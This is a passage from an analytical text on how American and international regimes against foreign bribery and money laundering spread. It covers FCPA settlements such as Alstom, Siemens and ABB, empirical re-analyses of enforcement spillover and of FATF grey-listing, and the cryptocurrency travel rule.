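The case of BAE, the British arms manufacturer, caused more friction. Britain's Serious Fraud Office had been investigating $2 billion in payments to Saudi officials over a sale of military aircraft. In 2006 the British government stopped the inquiry on national security grounds. American prosecutors then opened their own, and BAE pleaded guilty in 2010 and paid $400 million. One charge was that it had made false statements about its FCPA compliance programme. It also paid about $50 million in Britain for accounting offences in a separate case about Tanzania. The scandal prompted the UK Bribery Act of 2010.

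Other governments mostly let the United States prosecute their companies. Legal scholars call this negative comity. Under the "positive comity" of the 1991 antitrust agreement, by contrast, one side can ask the other to act. Acorn and Allen (2021) report in *Transnational Legal Spillover?* that by 2009, ten years after the convention took effect, only ten of its 33 original signatories other than the United States had completed even one foreign bribery case.

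Foreign companies account for nine of the ten largest FCPA settlements in Brewster's list, although 59% of all cases since 1977 have involved American companies. A study of cases from 1978 to 2018 found that the average penalty for American companies was less than a third of the average for foreign ones. Foreign companies may have had weaker controls, paid larger bribes or cooperated less. Some foreign observers suspect bias instead. The averages alone cannot show why the penalties differ.

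The suspicion was strongest in France. In 2010, American officials began investigating Alstom, a French maker of power equipment and trains, over more than $75 million in bribes for contracts worth $4 billion. Alstom refused to cooperate, and its investors expected a fine of about $1 billion. Already short of cash, it agreed to sell its power business to General Electric. Its shareholders approved the sale in December 2014, on the same day that it agreed to plead guilty and pay $772 million. Emmanuel Macron, then the economy minister, said he was convinced that the investigation had influenced the chief executive's decision to sell, but admitted he had no proof. A French parliamentary inquiry later found no evidence that General Electric had used the case as a tool, but it concluded that the threat of the fine had put pressure on Alstom.

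### How a prosecution exports a compliance programme

Under American law a company is criminally responsible for what any of its employees or agents does on its behalf. A conviction can bring a very large fine and exclusion from government contracts, so few companies want to risk a trial. Prosecutors usually offer a deferred prosecution agreement instead, under which they file charges but suspend them for a fixed period. The company admits the facts, pays a penalty, cooperates and changes how it operates. If it keeps its promises, the prosecutors drop the charges. American judges have almost no power to review the terms.

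Those terms may include new controls, a different board structure and an independent monitor, who checks from inside the company whether it is carrying out the reforms. The German engineering company Siemens made more than $805 million in corrupt payments from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and gave some executives bribery budgets of tens of millions of dollars. After German police raided its headquarters in 2006, Siemens reported possible violations to the American authorities. It pleaded guilty in 2008, paid $800 million each to the United States and Germany, and had to hire a monitor. The Americans accepted Theo Waigel, a former German finance minister, as the first monitor from outside the United States.

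The same policy gives companies a reason to act before anyone investigates them. Since 2023, a company that has an effective compliance programme, reports a violation immediately and cooperates to an extraordinary degree can avoid prosecution or get up to 75% off its fine.

Siemens could not have limited its new controls to its American business, because a bribe paid by a subsidiary in Argentina exposed the whole group. In Bradford's terms, the liability is legally non-divisible. But the FCPA already applied to Siemens, so its worldwide programme resulted from the statute's extraterritorial reach and was not strictly a de facto effect. The nearest thing to a de facto effect occurs further down the supply chain, where a company has reason to demand checks and anti-bribery clauses from distributors and consultants outside the FCPA's reach because it is liable for its agents' conduct.

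Some governments then wrote the compliance programme into law. Under the UK Bribery Act, a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery committed on its behalf, and the act covers any foreign company that does part of its business in Britain. A company with "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery has a complete defence, whereas in the United States a good programme earns only leniency. France's Sapin II law of 2016 went further by requiring companies with at least 500 employees and more than €100 million in turnover to set up a programme that includes risk assessments, training, accounting controls and checks on business partners. They can be penalised for not having one even if nobody has paid a bribe.

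Sapin II also gave French prosecutors a way to settle cases quickly, as Britain, Canada, Brazil and Singapore have given theirs. Large French companies supported the law. According to commentators whom Brewster cites, they wanted a credible prosecutor at home who might spare them prosecution in the United States. In Bradford's account, by contrast, exporters lobby for a foreign rule at home so that local rivals bear the same costs.

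The regime has spread very little technical content. The International Organization for Standardization's 2016 standard for anti-bribery management systems, ISO 37001, describes how an organisation should manage bribery risk, and a company can follow it whatever products it makes.

### ABB and the division of a fine

In 2018 the Justice Department adopted a policy against "piling on", which directed its lawyers to consider what a company was paying other authorities for the same misconduct. The lawyers had been experimenting with this since 2016. The department sets a total penalty and then credits the company for some or all of what it pays elsewhere. Brewster calls the result coordinated comity, in which governments investigate together, negotiate terms and divide the money.

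The 2022 settlement with ABB, a Swiss engineering company listed in New York, shows how the division works. ABB had paid service providers more than $37 million to bribe a senior official at Eskom, South Africa's state-owned electricity company, and had won a $160 million contract for work on a power station. According to the Department of Justice's *ABB Agrees to Pay Over $315 Million*, the penalty included a 25% discount for cooperation and remediation, which implies a starting figure of $420 million. The FCPA Clearinghouse's *Enforcement Action Dataset*, a Stanford Law School database, gives the credits:

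| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Justice Department penalty | 315 |
| Credit for payment to South Africa | −157.5 |
| Credit for payment to Switzerland | −11 |
| Credit for payment to Germany | −11 |
| Maximum credit for the SEC's civil fine | −63 |
| **Left for the Justice Department** | **72.5** |

The SEC's civil fine was $75 million, so with the full credit ABB paid $327 million, of which $147.5 million went to the two American agencies and $179.5 million to the three other countries. Had the authorities collected the same amounts without any crediting, the total would have been $569.5 million. The difference is only a rough guide to what ABB saved, because the authorities negotiated their shares together. The SEC also ordered ABB to give up $72.6 million in profits and interest, but treated this as paid because ABB had already compensated South Africa in a civil settlement. Green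 Building Africa reports that this earlier payment, to Eskom, was 1.56 billion rand and that the new money was to go into South Africa's Criminal Asset Recovery Account.

The agreement did not impose a monitor, but it required ABB to meet the Justice Department at least quarterly for three years and to report every year on its remediation and on tests of its compliance programme. ABB companies had already settled FCPA cases in 2004 and 2010, but this had not prevented the bribes in South Africa, which began in 2014.

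Coordination helps prosecutors get evidence from abroad, and it reduces a company's fear that confessing in one country will lead to separate punishment in several others. It can also change the terms of a settlement. In 2018 the French bank Société Générale split a $585 million penalty equally between France and the United States, and French authorities rather than an American monitor supervised its reforms.

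American prosecutors still decide whom to include. Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company, and its subsidiary bribed officials in twelve countries, but Brazil was the only one of the twelve to take part in the 2016 settlement. Airbus had no American listing, and it had disclosed its bribery to the French and British authorities as well as the American ones. The Justice Department was still unwilling to leave the case to France and Britain, and all three countries settled with the company together in 2020. The department based its jurisdiction partly on emails that Airbus had sent from the United States, and kept about 15% of the penalty. Kevin Davis, Guillermo Jorge and Maíra Machado, who study anti-corruption law, have criticised American enforcement for leaving other states little room to develop different approaches. Brewster accepts that joint settlements bring more countries into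 line with the American model, but considers them better than the United States acting alone.

### Did American cases make other states prosecute?

The spread of anti-bribery statutes is easy to document. Whether American cases also caused other governments to enforce them is disputed.

Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman argued in *The Long Arm of the Law* (2011) that American prosecutions led other countries to enforce their own foreign bribery laws. A government that ignores foreign bribery saves effort and protects its exporters. An American case against one of its companies can put pressure on that government by alerting other companies to the risk, winning resources for domestic investigators, and giving opposition parties an issue. Using data from 1998 to 2008, they estimated that an American case multiplied the odds that the company's home state would bring its first case by about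 21. If a state had a 2% chance of bringing its first case in a given year, an American prosecution would raise that chance to about 30%.

Acorn and Allen repeated the analysis for the 29 original OECD signatories with data up to 2018, and changed it in three steps.

Kaczmarek and Newman had relied on unofficial reports compiled by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Acorn and Allen first replaced these with the OECD's official records and added ten more years of cases. With the same basic design, they found a multiplier of 4.5 instead of 21. (They describe the decline as 80 to 85%, but a fall from 21 to 4.5 is 79%.) A multiplier of 4.5 would raise the 2% chance to between 8 and 9%.

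The second step was to count later cases. In the original design a country left the data after its first case. Germany, which has enforced its law almost every year since 2005, therefore looked much like Hungary, whose two dozen or so actions all came from a single investigation. If American pressure really ends a government's habit of inaction, it should make the second and third cases more likely too. Acorn and Allen kept each country in the data and restarted the clock after every year in which it completed a case. In simplified form, their model is:

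rate of new enforcement = baseline × exp(β₁ × American case + β₂ × exposure + other controls + country effect)

The baseline depends on how long ago the country's last case was and whether the country has enforced before. The country effect accounts for lasting differences between countries that the other variables don't. Without exposure in the model, the multiplier was 2.9 for a country's first case and 1.8 for later cases. The estimate for later cases is not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

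The third step was to add exposure to corruption. A country whose companies sell heavily to corrupt governments will have more bribery to prosecute, and its companies will also attract more American investigations. Home and American cases could then rise together without one causing the other. Acorn and Allen measured exposure by the logarithm of a country's exports to states in the lower half of a corruption index. After they added it, neither effect of American cases was distinguishable from zero:

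| Design | First case | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1998–2008 | 21 | not studied |
| Same design, data to 2018 | 4.5 | not studied |
| Later cases included | 2.9 | 1.8* |
| Exposure included | 1.6* | 1.2* |

*Multipliers; an asterisk marks those not distinguishable from 1, which means no effect.*

The re-analysis gives good reason to reject a twentyfold effect, but not to reject a modest one. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% range for first cases in the last row is about 0.5 to 4.6, and for later cases about 0.6 to 2.6. American cases could have doubled the rate of enforcement without these data reliably showing it.

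The exposure measure depends on total exports, and the model controls for income per person but not for the size of the economy. So some of the measure's effect may arise because large countries have more companies and more prosecutors.

Acorn and Allen record four years in which the Netherlands enforced its foreign bribery law. In two of them, 2016 and 2017, the cases were against the telecoms companies VimpelCom and Telia, and Brewster lists both as joint settlements with the United States. Dutch prosecutors were active, but those two cases don't show that they would have acted without American involvement.

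### Less bribery, or different bribers

A company covered by the FCPA can respond to enforcement by improving its controls or by leaving countries where bribes are common. In a 2020 working paper, Hans Christensen, Mark Maffett and Thomas Rauter studied the sharp rise in enforcement in the mid-2000s. They found that companies subject to the act put more resources into internal controls when they bought businesses in corrupt countries, but also invested less in those countries. The first result suggests that the compliance norm changed practice abroad. The second is harder to interpret, because a company that leaves may be replaced by one that still pays bribes.

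Economists call this leakage, and the FCPA is an early example. In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), James Hines found that American business activity in corrupt countries fell after 1977 by several measures, including investment and aircraft sales. He concluded that the act had weakened American firms' competitive position without doing much to reduce bribery. Shang-Jin Wei disputed part of this in 1997, finding that American investors were no more averse to corruption than the average investor from other OECD countries.

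The convention narrowed the gap but did not close it, because some exporting states have not joined. A 2021 study by Terrence Chapman, Nathan Jensen and colleagues found evidence among foreign investors in Vietnam that the convention had increased bribery by companies from countries outside it. The FCPA helps to limit this problem because it covers issuers, including Chinese companies listed in New York, even though China has not joined the convention. But a company that expects to depend on bribes can raise its capital elsewhere, so the regime does not fully meet Bradford's condition that its targets cannot move away.

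Stefan Zeume found in 2017 that companies operating in corrupt countries lost market value after Britain tightened its bribery law. Investors therefore expected the law to make those companies lose contracts or spend more on compliance.

### The regime after February 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to pause FCPA enforcement for 180 days, review existing cases and write new guidelines. In the order, he said that the way officials had enforced the act harmed American companies' ability to compete, the same worry that had kept prosecutors cautious before 1997. The order did not bind the SEC. Five days earlier, the Attorney General had told prosecutors to concentrate on bribery linked to drug cartels and other criminal organisations.

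Brewster disputes the order's premise because American prosecutors had applied the same rules to most large foreign rivals, with higher average penalties. She argues that weaker enforcement also removes a check on those rivals.

The Justice Department issued new guidelines on 9 June 2025. They require a senior official to approve each new investigation and give priority to cases that involve criminal organisations, harm to identifiable American competitors, or threats to national security. Prosecutors must leave routine business practices alone and consider whether a foreign authority is willing and able to handle the case. The last requirement could be a considerable change, because the department had refused to leave the Airbus case to two capable European prosecutors.

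Enforcement resumed with a narrower scope. In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute Liberty Mutual, an American insurer whose Indian subsidiary had bribed officials at state-owned banks, after the company reported the conduct and agreed to give up $4.7 million. In November, Comcel, a mobile phone company in Guatemala, agreed to pay about $118 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. Some of the cash it used for bribes came from drug trafficking, so the case closely fit the new priorities.

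In March 2025 the Serious Fraud Office and its French and Swiss counterparts announced a joint anti-corruption task force, but they would find it hard to replace the United States. In 2022 Transparency International classed only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers of the convention, and European penalties are generally lower. The UK Bribery Act reaches foreign companies that do business in Britain, but most other countries apply their foreign bribery laws only to their own nationals.

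If exposure to corruption drives home-state enforcement, as Acorn and Allen argue, European cases should continue at roughly their previous rate without American pressure. If companies and governments in Europe were acting mainly to avoid American prosecutors, that rate should fall. It will take time to find out, because these cases are slow (Alstom's took four years).

Companies also have a reason to keep their programmes for now. American prosecutors generally have five years to bring a bribery charge and six to bring a criminal accounting charge, so a company that paid a bribe in 2025 could still face charges under the next president.

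## Money laundering: the task force, its lists and the crypto travel rule

Money laundering is the disguising of criminal income so that its owner can spend or invest it. Anti-bribery law makes companies police their own staff, whereas anti-laundering law requires banks to check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments to the state. The United States developed many of these duties, and the Financial Action Task Force spread them to nearly every government, although it has no power to make law. Since 2019 the task force has also asked governments to apply one of the duties, known as the travel rule, to cryptocurrency companies, which had no technical means of obeying it at the time.

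### The American template

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Congress wanted to stop criminals from depositing large amounts of cash unnoticed and Americans from hiding income in foreign accounts. Many banks neglected these duties until 1985, when the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report more than $1 billion in cash shipments to and from foreign banks.

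The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986 made money laundering a federal crime. It also banned splitting a deposit into smaller ones to stay under the reporting threshold. The next year, regulators began requiring banks to run compliance programmes. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), a programme must now include internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer, training and continuing checks on customers.

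The checks on customers go by the name "know your customer". Before opening an account, the bank identifies the customer and verifies the documents. If the customer is a company, the bank also looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. It asks what the account is for, and afterwards compares the payments with the answer. Suppose a café expects to deposit $20,000 a month and starts to receive $300,000 from companies abroad. The bank has to report this to the government without telling the café. (Some AI policy proposals would put a similar duty on sellers of computing power.)

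Many foreign banks did not have these costs, and criminals could move their money to those banks. In 1988 Congress told the Treasury to negotiate with other governments over records of large cash transactions in dollars. It threatened to shut the banks of uncooperative countries out of dollar clearing, the system through which banks settle dollar payments.

A year later the G7 summit in Paris created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Its founders were the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, according to Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. In 1990 FATF published forty recommendations, calling on governments to criminalise money laundering, require banks to identify customers and report suspicions, and help each other's investigators.

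After the September 2001 attacks, FATF added recommendations on terrorist financing, and the USA PATRIOT Act tightened the American rules. Zagaris (2004), in *The Merging of the Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism*, describes how the two fields became one regime, which FATF and the United Nations then promoted worldwide. FATF has about forty members, but most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies committed to the same recommendations. The network covers 205 jurisdictions.

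### Grading the law and its results

Since the recommendations are not binding, FATF relies on peer review, which it calls mutual evaluation. A country goes through one roughly every ten years:

1. Assessors from other governments and international bodies compare the country's laws with the forty recommendations. They grade each one as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
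2. They visit the country and grade eleven outcomes, such as whether the authorities prosecute launderers and confiscate criminal money. The grades for effectiveness are high, substantial, moderate and low.
3. The country comments on a draft, and FATF's members discuss the report before they publish it.
4. A country with poor grades usually gets about a year to improve before FATF decides whether to list it.

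FATF's 2013 method added grades for results to its grades for laws. A government that copies another country's money-laundering statute can now get a good grade for its law and a low one for its results if its courts never convict anyone. The grades for results measure the enforcement gap directly, and more systematically than the antitrust or anti-bribery regimes do.

The gap between countries' laws and their results is wide. FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the forty recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. But in the least developed countries, 84% of the outcomes that assessors have graded received the lowest mark, FATF's president said in October 2026 (The Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

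Powerful members can more easily ignore a poor rating. In 2016 assessors rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. In 2021 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies. FATF has never put the United States on its lists. FATF members adopted a new evaluation of the United States in October 2026 and planned to publish it in December.

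### How a listing can cost a country money

FATF keeps two lists. Countries on the grey list, formally "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", have agreed to fix weaknesses under an action plan with deadlines. The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can include restricting financial dealings, and to apply closer checks to Myanmar. Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026) lists 22 grey-listed countries after February 2026. In June, Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina joined and Namibia and Algeria left, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026). Four more countries left in October, reducing the total to 18.

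Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. According to National Law Review, it does not oblige American banks to apply closer checks to every customer connected with the country. Any harm to the country comes from how banks choose to respond, especially those that provide correspondent accounts.

Suppose an importer in Nairobi has to pay a German supplier in dollars. The importer's Kenyan bank has no American branch, so it pays through a dollar account at a New York bank, called its correspondent. The correspondent has no direct dealings with the importer, but American law requires it to assess the risk the Kenyan bank poses. That assessment includes the quality of Kenya's laws and supervision, for which a grey-listing by the task force is relevant evidence.

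The New York bank has a commercial reason to keep the account as long as

R > M + p × L

where R is its yearly revenue from the account, M is the cost of monitoring it, p is the yearly chance that dirty money gets through and leads to a penalty, and L is the size of the penalty. Suppose R is $200,000, M is $80,000, p is 0.5% and L is $10 million. The account costs $130,000 a year and earns a profit of $70,000. After the listing, the bank spends $140,000 on monitoring and puts p at 1%. The cost rises to $240,000, so the bank must raise its fees or close the account. If the same account brought in $2 million, the bank would keep it. Small banks in small economies are therefore the most likely to lose their correspondents, even if they have done nothing wrong.

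Losing a correspondent affects trade as well as banks. *International Institutions and Spillover Effects*, a study of how banking rules affect commerce, notes that about a third of all trade depends on bank financing. The study attributes part of the shrinking of the global banking network to efforts against illicit finance. Efforts to reduce financial risk in general also contribute, so FATF's lists cannot account for all of it.

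### Do capital flows fall?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argued that the lists work through the market. International banks move money out of listed countries, which raises the cost of keeping weak laws, and governments respond by changing them. She found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime. In quarterly data for 2010 to 2015, listing was also associated with a fall of about 14% in what a country's banks owed to lenders abroad, after controlling for inflation, growth, debt and other conditions.

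Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, questioned this market mechanism, and in later work they reran her regression. Her controls had many missing values, so the estimate used only 10 of the 47 countries that FATF had listed. Without the controls, the larger sample gave a different answer:

| Data in the regression | Country-quarters | Change in foreign bank lending |
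|---|---|---|
| Original sample with controls | 656 | −14% |
| Original sample without controls | 656 | −14% |
| All countries with lending data, no controls | 2,680 | −3%* |
| Larger sample, missing controls estimated | 2,500 | +5%* |

*An asterisk marks estimates not distinguishable from zero.*

They also tried a newer method, which compares each group of newly listed countries with countries that FATF never listed, and found no significant effect on lending, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. But the lending estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as Morse's.

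Their interviews suggest why banks might react weakly. A bank may consult dozens of country lists, and it can buy detailed files on individual clients from specialist companies. A group of thirteen large global banks has written a standard questionnaire for vetting correspondents, and none of its 107 questions is about FATF's lists.

Two other studies did find a fall in capital. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, used machine learning and found a "large and statistically significant reduction in capital inflows". Only a few countries are on the list at any time, while hundreds of economic conditions could explain a change in their capital flows. An algorithm can choose which of these conditions to control for, so the result depends less on the researcher's choice.

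Lagarda and Verastegui also let an algorithm choose the controls, and estimated an equation that in simplified form is:

inflows = country effect + quarter effect + β × grey-listed + controls + error

The study estimates that grey-listing reduces a country's bank and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6% of its quarterly GDP. As a check, it compared flows shortly before and after FATF published each listing, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Outflows changed less. Countries that came off the list recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss, probably because banks have to pay to reopen correspondent accounts they have closed.

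The comparison around the publication date assumes that nothing else changed then, which is hard to guarantee. It also misses anything banks did earlier, when the bad evaluation came out. But its result agrees with a 2016 study of payment messages by Matthew Collin and colleagues, which found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer cross-border payments. Lagarda and Verastegui, who cite that study, found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing countries with open economies. An effect that varies so much between countries is easy to miss in a small, mixed sample. The evidence suggests that some countries do lose capital, but how much remains uncertain.

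Governments may change their laws even if the loss never comes. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) describes how businesses and civil society groups have used the feared cost of a listing to press governments to comply, and how governments have used it to weaken opposition to new laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance think the belief that a listing is costly explains most of the lists' influence. That belief also complicates Morse's finding about legislation. FATF generally asks listed countries to criminalize terrorist financing if they have not done so, and a government might pass the law to get off the list whatever banks had done.

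### South Africa, 2021 to 2025

FATF's 2021 evaluation of South Africa found serious weaknesses. The South African tax agency, SARS, says in *South Africa's exit from the FATF grey list* (2025) that "state capture" had made them worse. The term refers to the years when businessmen close to President Jacob Zuma gained control over public bodies, and SARS counts itself among the institutions affected.

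South Africa's parliament passed a law in December 2022, while the country still had a chance to avoid FATF's grey list, that amended several statutes and, among other things, made companies record their beneficial owners. IFC Review's *South Africa removed from FATF increased monitoring list* (2025) counts this law among the improvements FATF had asked for. FATF grey-listed the country in February 2023 anyway, with a 22-item action plan. Most of the items concerned whether officials were using the laws.

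By February 2025 South Africa had addressed 20 of the 22 items, according to National Treasury's *Treasury on Financial Action Task Force progress update* (2025). It addressed the last two by June. In National Treasury's *Treasury on FATF greylisting progress* (2025), officials described these two as "often considered to be the most difficult" and credited a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of complex laundering and terrorist financing. FATF assessors visited in July to check that the reforms would last, and FATF removed the country from the list on 24 October 2025, after 32 months.

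The threat of listing was enough to get the statute passed, but the prosecutions came while the country was on the list. Investigations and prosecutions had also increased in Côte d'Ivoire by the end of its two-year listing, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

South Africa's output is roughly $100 billion a quarter. If it suffered the average effect that Lagarda and Verastegui estimate, it lost $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion of inflows in each quarter near the listing date. Its actual loss may have been quite different.

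### Cutting off a foreign bank

FATF can only recommend, but the United States can act against a foreign bank directly because dollar payments usually pass through American banks. Nearly nine in ten foreign exchange trades have the dollar on one side. In the rule for a company's decision, E, the profit at stake in the regulating market, includes most of an international bank's foreign business, so leaving that market is rarely realistic.

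Under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the Treasury can, without a conviction, declare a foreign bank or a whole country a "primary money laundering concern" and forbid American banks to hold correspondent accounts for it. On 13 February 2018 it proposed this measure against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks. Customers withdrew their money, and by 24 February, before the proposed ban had taken effect, the European Central Bank had declared the bank to be failing.

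American officials can also demand records from any foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. If the foreign bank refuses, they can order the American bank that holds the account to close it. Blocking statutes gave companies some protection against document orders in antitrust cases, but no government can order an American bank to keep serving a foreign one.

Prosecutors use the same dependence. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving dollars for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba in breach of American sanctions. It paid almost $9 billion and lost the right to clear certain dollar payments for a year. The case gave other banks outside the United States good reason to check their customers against American sanctions lists, even when their own governments had not imposed the same sanctions.

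The lever is weaker against businesses that can operate without banks. In October 2025 the Treasury used section 311 against Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate. FATF (2026), a yearly update on virtual assets, reports that Huione laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million from North Korean cyber thefts. Huione had also used stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers promise to keep them worth a dollar. After one issuer froze more than $29 million of Huione's holdings, Huione launched its own stablecoin and advertised it as impossible to freeze.

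### A duty without a system to carry it

The duty that FATF extended to cryptocurrency in 2019 also came from the United States. Since 1996 American banks have had to pass on the payer's name and other details with any transfer of $3,000 or more. People call this the travel rule because the information travels with the money. FATF adopted a similar rule for bank transfers after September 2001. Banks could comply because SWIFT, the messaging network that most of them use for international payments, has fields for the payer and the payee.

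A Bitcoin transaction has no fields for the names of the sender and recipient. It records amounts and addresses, which are strings of characters that anyone can generate without giving a name. An address does not show whether it belongs to an exchange (a company that trades and holds cryptocurrency for customers) or to an individual who keeps the coins in private software. Putting names in the transaction would publish them permanently, so the data needs a separate channel, which the industry did not have in 2019.

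In May 2019 the US Treasury confirmed that its own travel rule covered cryptocurrency companies. In June, under an American president, FATF asked all governments to impose the duty. For transfers of $1,000 or €1,000 and above, the sending company must collect and pass on the payer's name, address or identity number, and account, along with the payee's name and account. It has to do this immediately and securely. If a customer of exchange A wants to send coins to an address that a friend has supplied, A has to:

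1. Find out whether the address belongs to another company or to a private wallet.
2. Identify the company, say exchange B, and check that A can trust it with personal data.
3. Send the data to B in a form that B's computers can read.
4. Wait while B compares the payee's name with its own records and checks the payer against sanctions lists.

FATF left the technology to the industry. In May 2020 a working group of three trade associations published a common data format, IVMS101, which standardises what A sends in step 3. It has separate entries for the payer, the payee and the two companies. It splits each name into parts and gives each part a code showing, for example, whether it is a legal name or a birth name. It also sets fixed forms for dates, countries and identity documents, and rules for names in other alphabets. Without such a format, B's computer might read a Korean family name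 as a first name and reject a legitimate payment.

IVMS101 defines the message but not its delivery. Several groups built delivery protocols, and they disagreed mainly about how companies should find and trust each other:

| Protocol | Who started it | How companies connect |
|---|---|---|
| TRISA | CipherTrace, a blockchain analysis company | A directory checks companies and issues digital certificates, and members then exchange encrypted data |
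| Travel Rule Protocol | Banks and crypto custodians, including Standard Chartered and ING | The payee's company issues an address that also shows where to send the data |
| TRUST | Coinbase and other American exchanges | Approved members send data directly to each other |

South Korea had two further systems, run by rival exchanges. They were not yet connected when the Korean rule took effect in March 2022, so at first customers could not move coins freely between exchanges that used different systems.

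Competing protocols are a problem because two exchanges may not share one. Suppose there are four protocols of equal size, with no links between them. If each exchange joins one, two exchanges chosen at random will share a protocol only a quarter of the time. If each joins two, the chance of sharing at least one rises to five in six, but every exchange pays for two systems. Many companies instead pay a vendor that connects to several protocols. One agreed protocol would be cheaper for the industry as a whole, but the group that owned it would have an advantage over the others.

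### Partners without the rule

Governments adopted the travel rule at different times, which the industry calls the sunrise problem. Switzerland and Singapore applied it by early 2020, Britain from September 2023 and the EU from the end of 2024. An exchange in a country without the rule may have no system for receiving the data and no legal reason to build one. An exchange that must send the data can refuse the transfer and lose the customer to a less careful competitor, or go ahead and risk a penalty. Sending personal data to a company with poor security may also breach data protection law.

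The rules also differ. The EU applies its version to transfers of any size between companies, while FATF's full duty starts at 1,000 dollars or euros and the American rule at $3,000. An exchange that serves all these markets can run fewer versions of its compliance process by collecting data on every transfer.

FATF has tracked adoption through surveys in which governments report on themselves:

| Year | Jurisdictions with a travel rule law | Share of those counted |
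|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 of 90 | 39% |
| 2024 | 65 of 94 | 69% |
| 2025 | 85 of 117 | 73% |
| 2026 | 91 of 109 | 83% |

The last rise, from 73 to 83%, overstates the progress, because only six more jurisdictions had the law and the number counted had fallen by eight. The 91 with the law are 44% of all 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network. That share understates how much of the crypto business the rule covers, because trading is concentrated. FATF also tracks a group of jurisdictions with large crypto sectors, which hold about 97% of the market.

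Enforcement is further behind. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 had issued no findings or directives and taken no other supervisory action on the travel rule. That is 60%, although the summary of FATF's update puts it at "almost half". Independent assessors also rate compliance lower than governments do in their own answers. Of the 149 jurisdictions assessed on whether they require crypto companies to take preventive measures, including the travel rule, only 43 met or mostly met the requirement. Some of those assessments predate recent laws, and they all cover measures besides the travel rule.

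The rule has gaps even where governments enforce it. It does not cover payments between two private wallets, because no company handles them. Some offshore exchanges advise customers to hide their location with a virtual private network, and they can charge less because they spend less on compliance. Others get into the regulated system by posing as ordinary customers and opening accounts at licensed exchanges. About a third of jurisdictions with licensing rules now require some offshore companies to get a licence as well. A growing number of governments have banned crypto businesses instead, 33 of them wholly or partly by 2026. FATF permits this, but the trade goes unsupervised if nobody enforces the ban.

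The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 FATF's members agreed to a new review of jurisdictions with large crypto sectors and to faster follow-up. FATF can press governments to pass the travel rule and supervise companies, but it has not chosen a protocol. The common charger directive could name a connector because engineers had already settled on one. The travel rule became a legal duty before the industry had agreed on a standard, and seven years later companies share a data format but still deliver the data in several ways.

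### Compliance on paper

Critics say that governments satisfy FATF by passing laws while criminals keep most of their money. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with the recommendation to criminalize money laundering. She contrasts this with leaked data showing that staff at HSBC's Swiss bank had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and with the Panama Papers, which revealed banks and law firms doing business with tax evaders, corrupt officials and terrorists.

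Experiments support the criticism. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman approached banks around the world as fictitious clients whose requests should have raised suspicion. Many banks failed to check them properly, including some in wealthy countries that had helped write the rules. Mentioning FATF's requirements in the request made no significant difference.

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. Ronald Pol, who studies the effectiveness of anti-money-laundering laws, argued in 2020 that they reduce criminals' finances by less than 0.1% and that compliance costs over a hundred times what the authorities recover. Poor countries can suffer most from this mismatch between costs and results. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2025 study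 by Nkechikwu Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, which argues that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance with real economic costs.

Defenders reply that seizures are a poor measure of success. Bank records help police solve crimes other than laundering, and some criminals may give up a scheme because they can't bank the proceeds. The estimates also depend on guesses about the total amount of criminal money, which nobody can observe. These are fair objections to the precise figures, but they don't show that the system works. Deterrence is as hard to observe here as with cartels. One possible test is launderers' fees, which effective controls should raise.

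FATF has responded by putting more emphasis on effectiveness in the round of evaluations that began in late 2025. In October 2026 its members also agreed to tailored assessments for countries with little administrative capacity. South Africa's next evaluation is due in 2026–2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). Assessors will then be able to see whether its prosecutors kept bringing complex cases after the country left the list.

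## Data protection: European law in foreign statutes and in software

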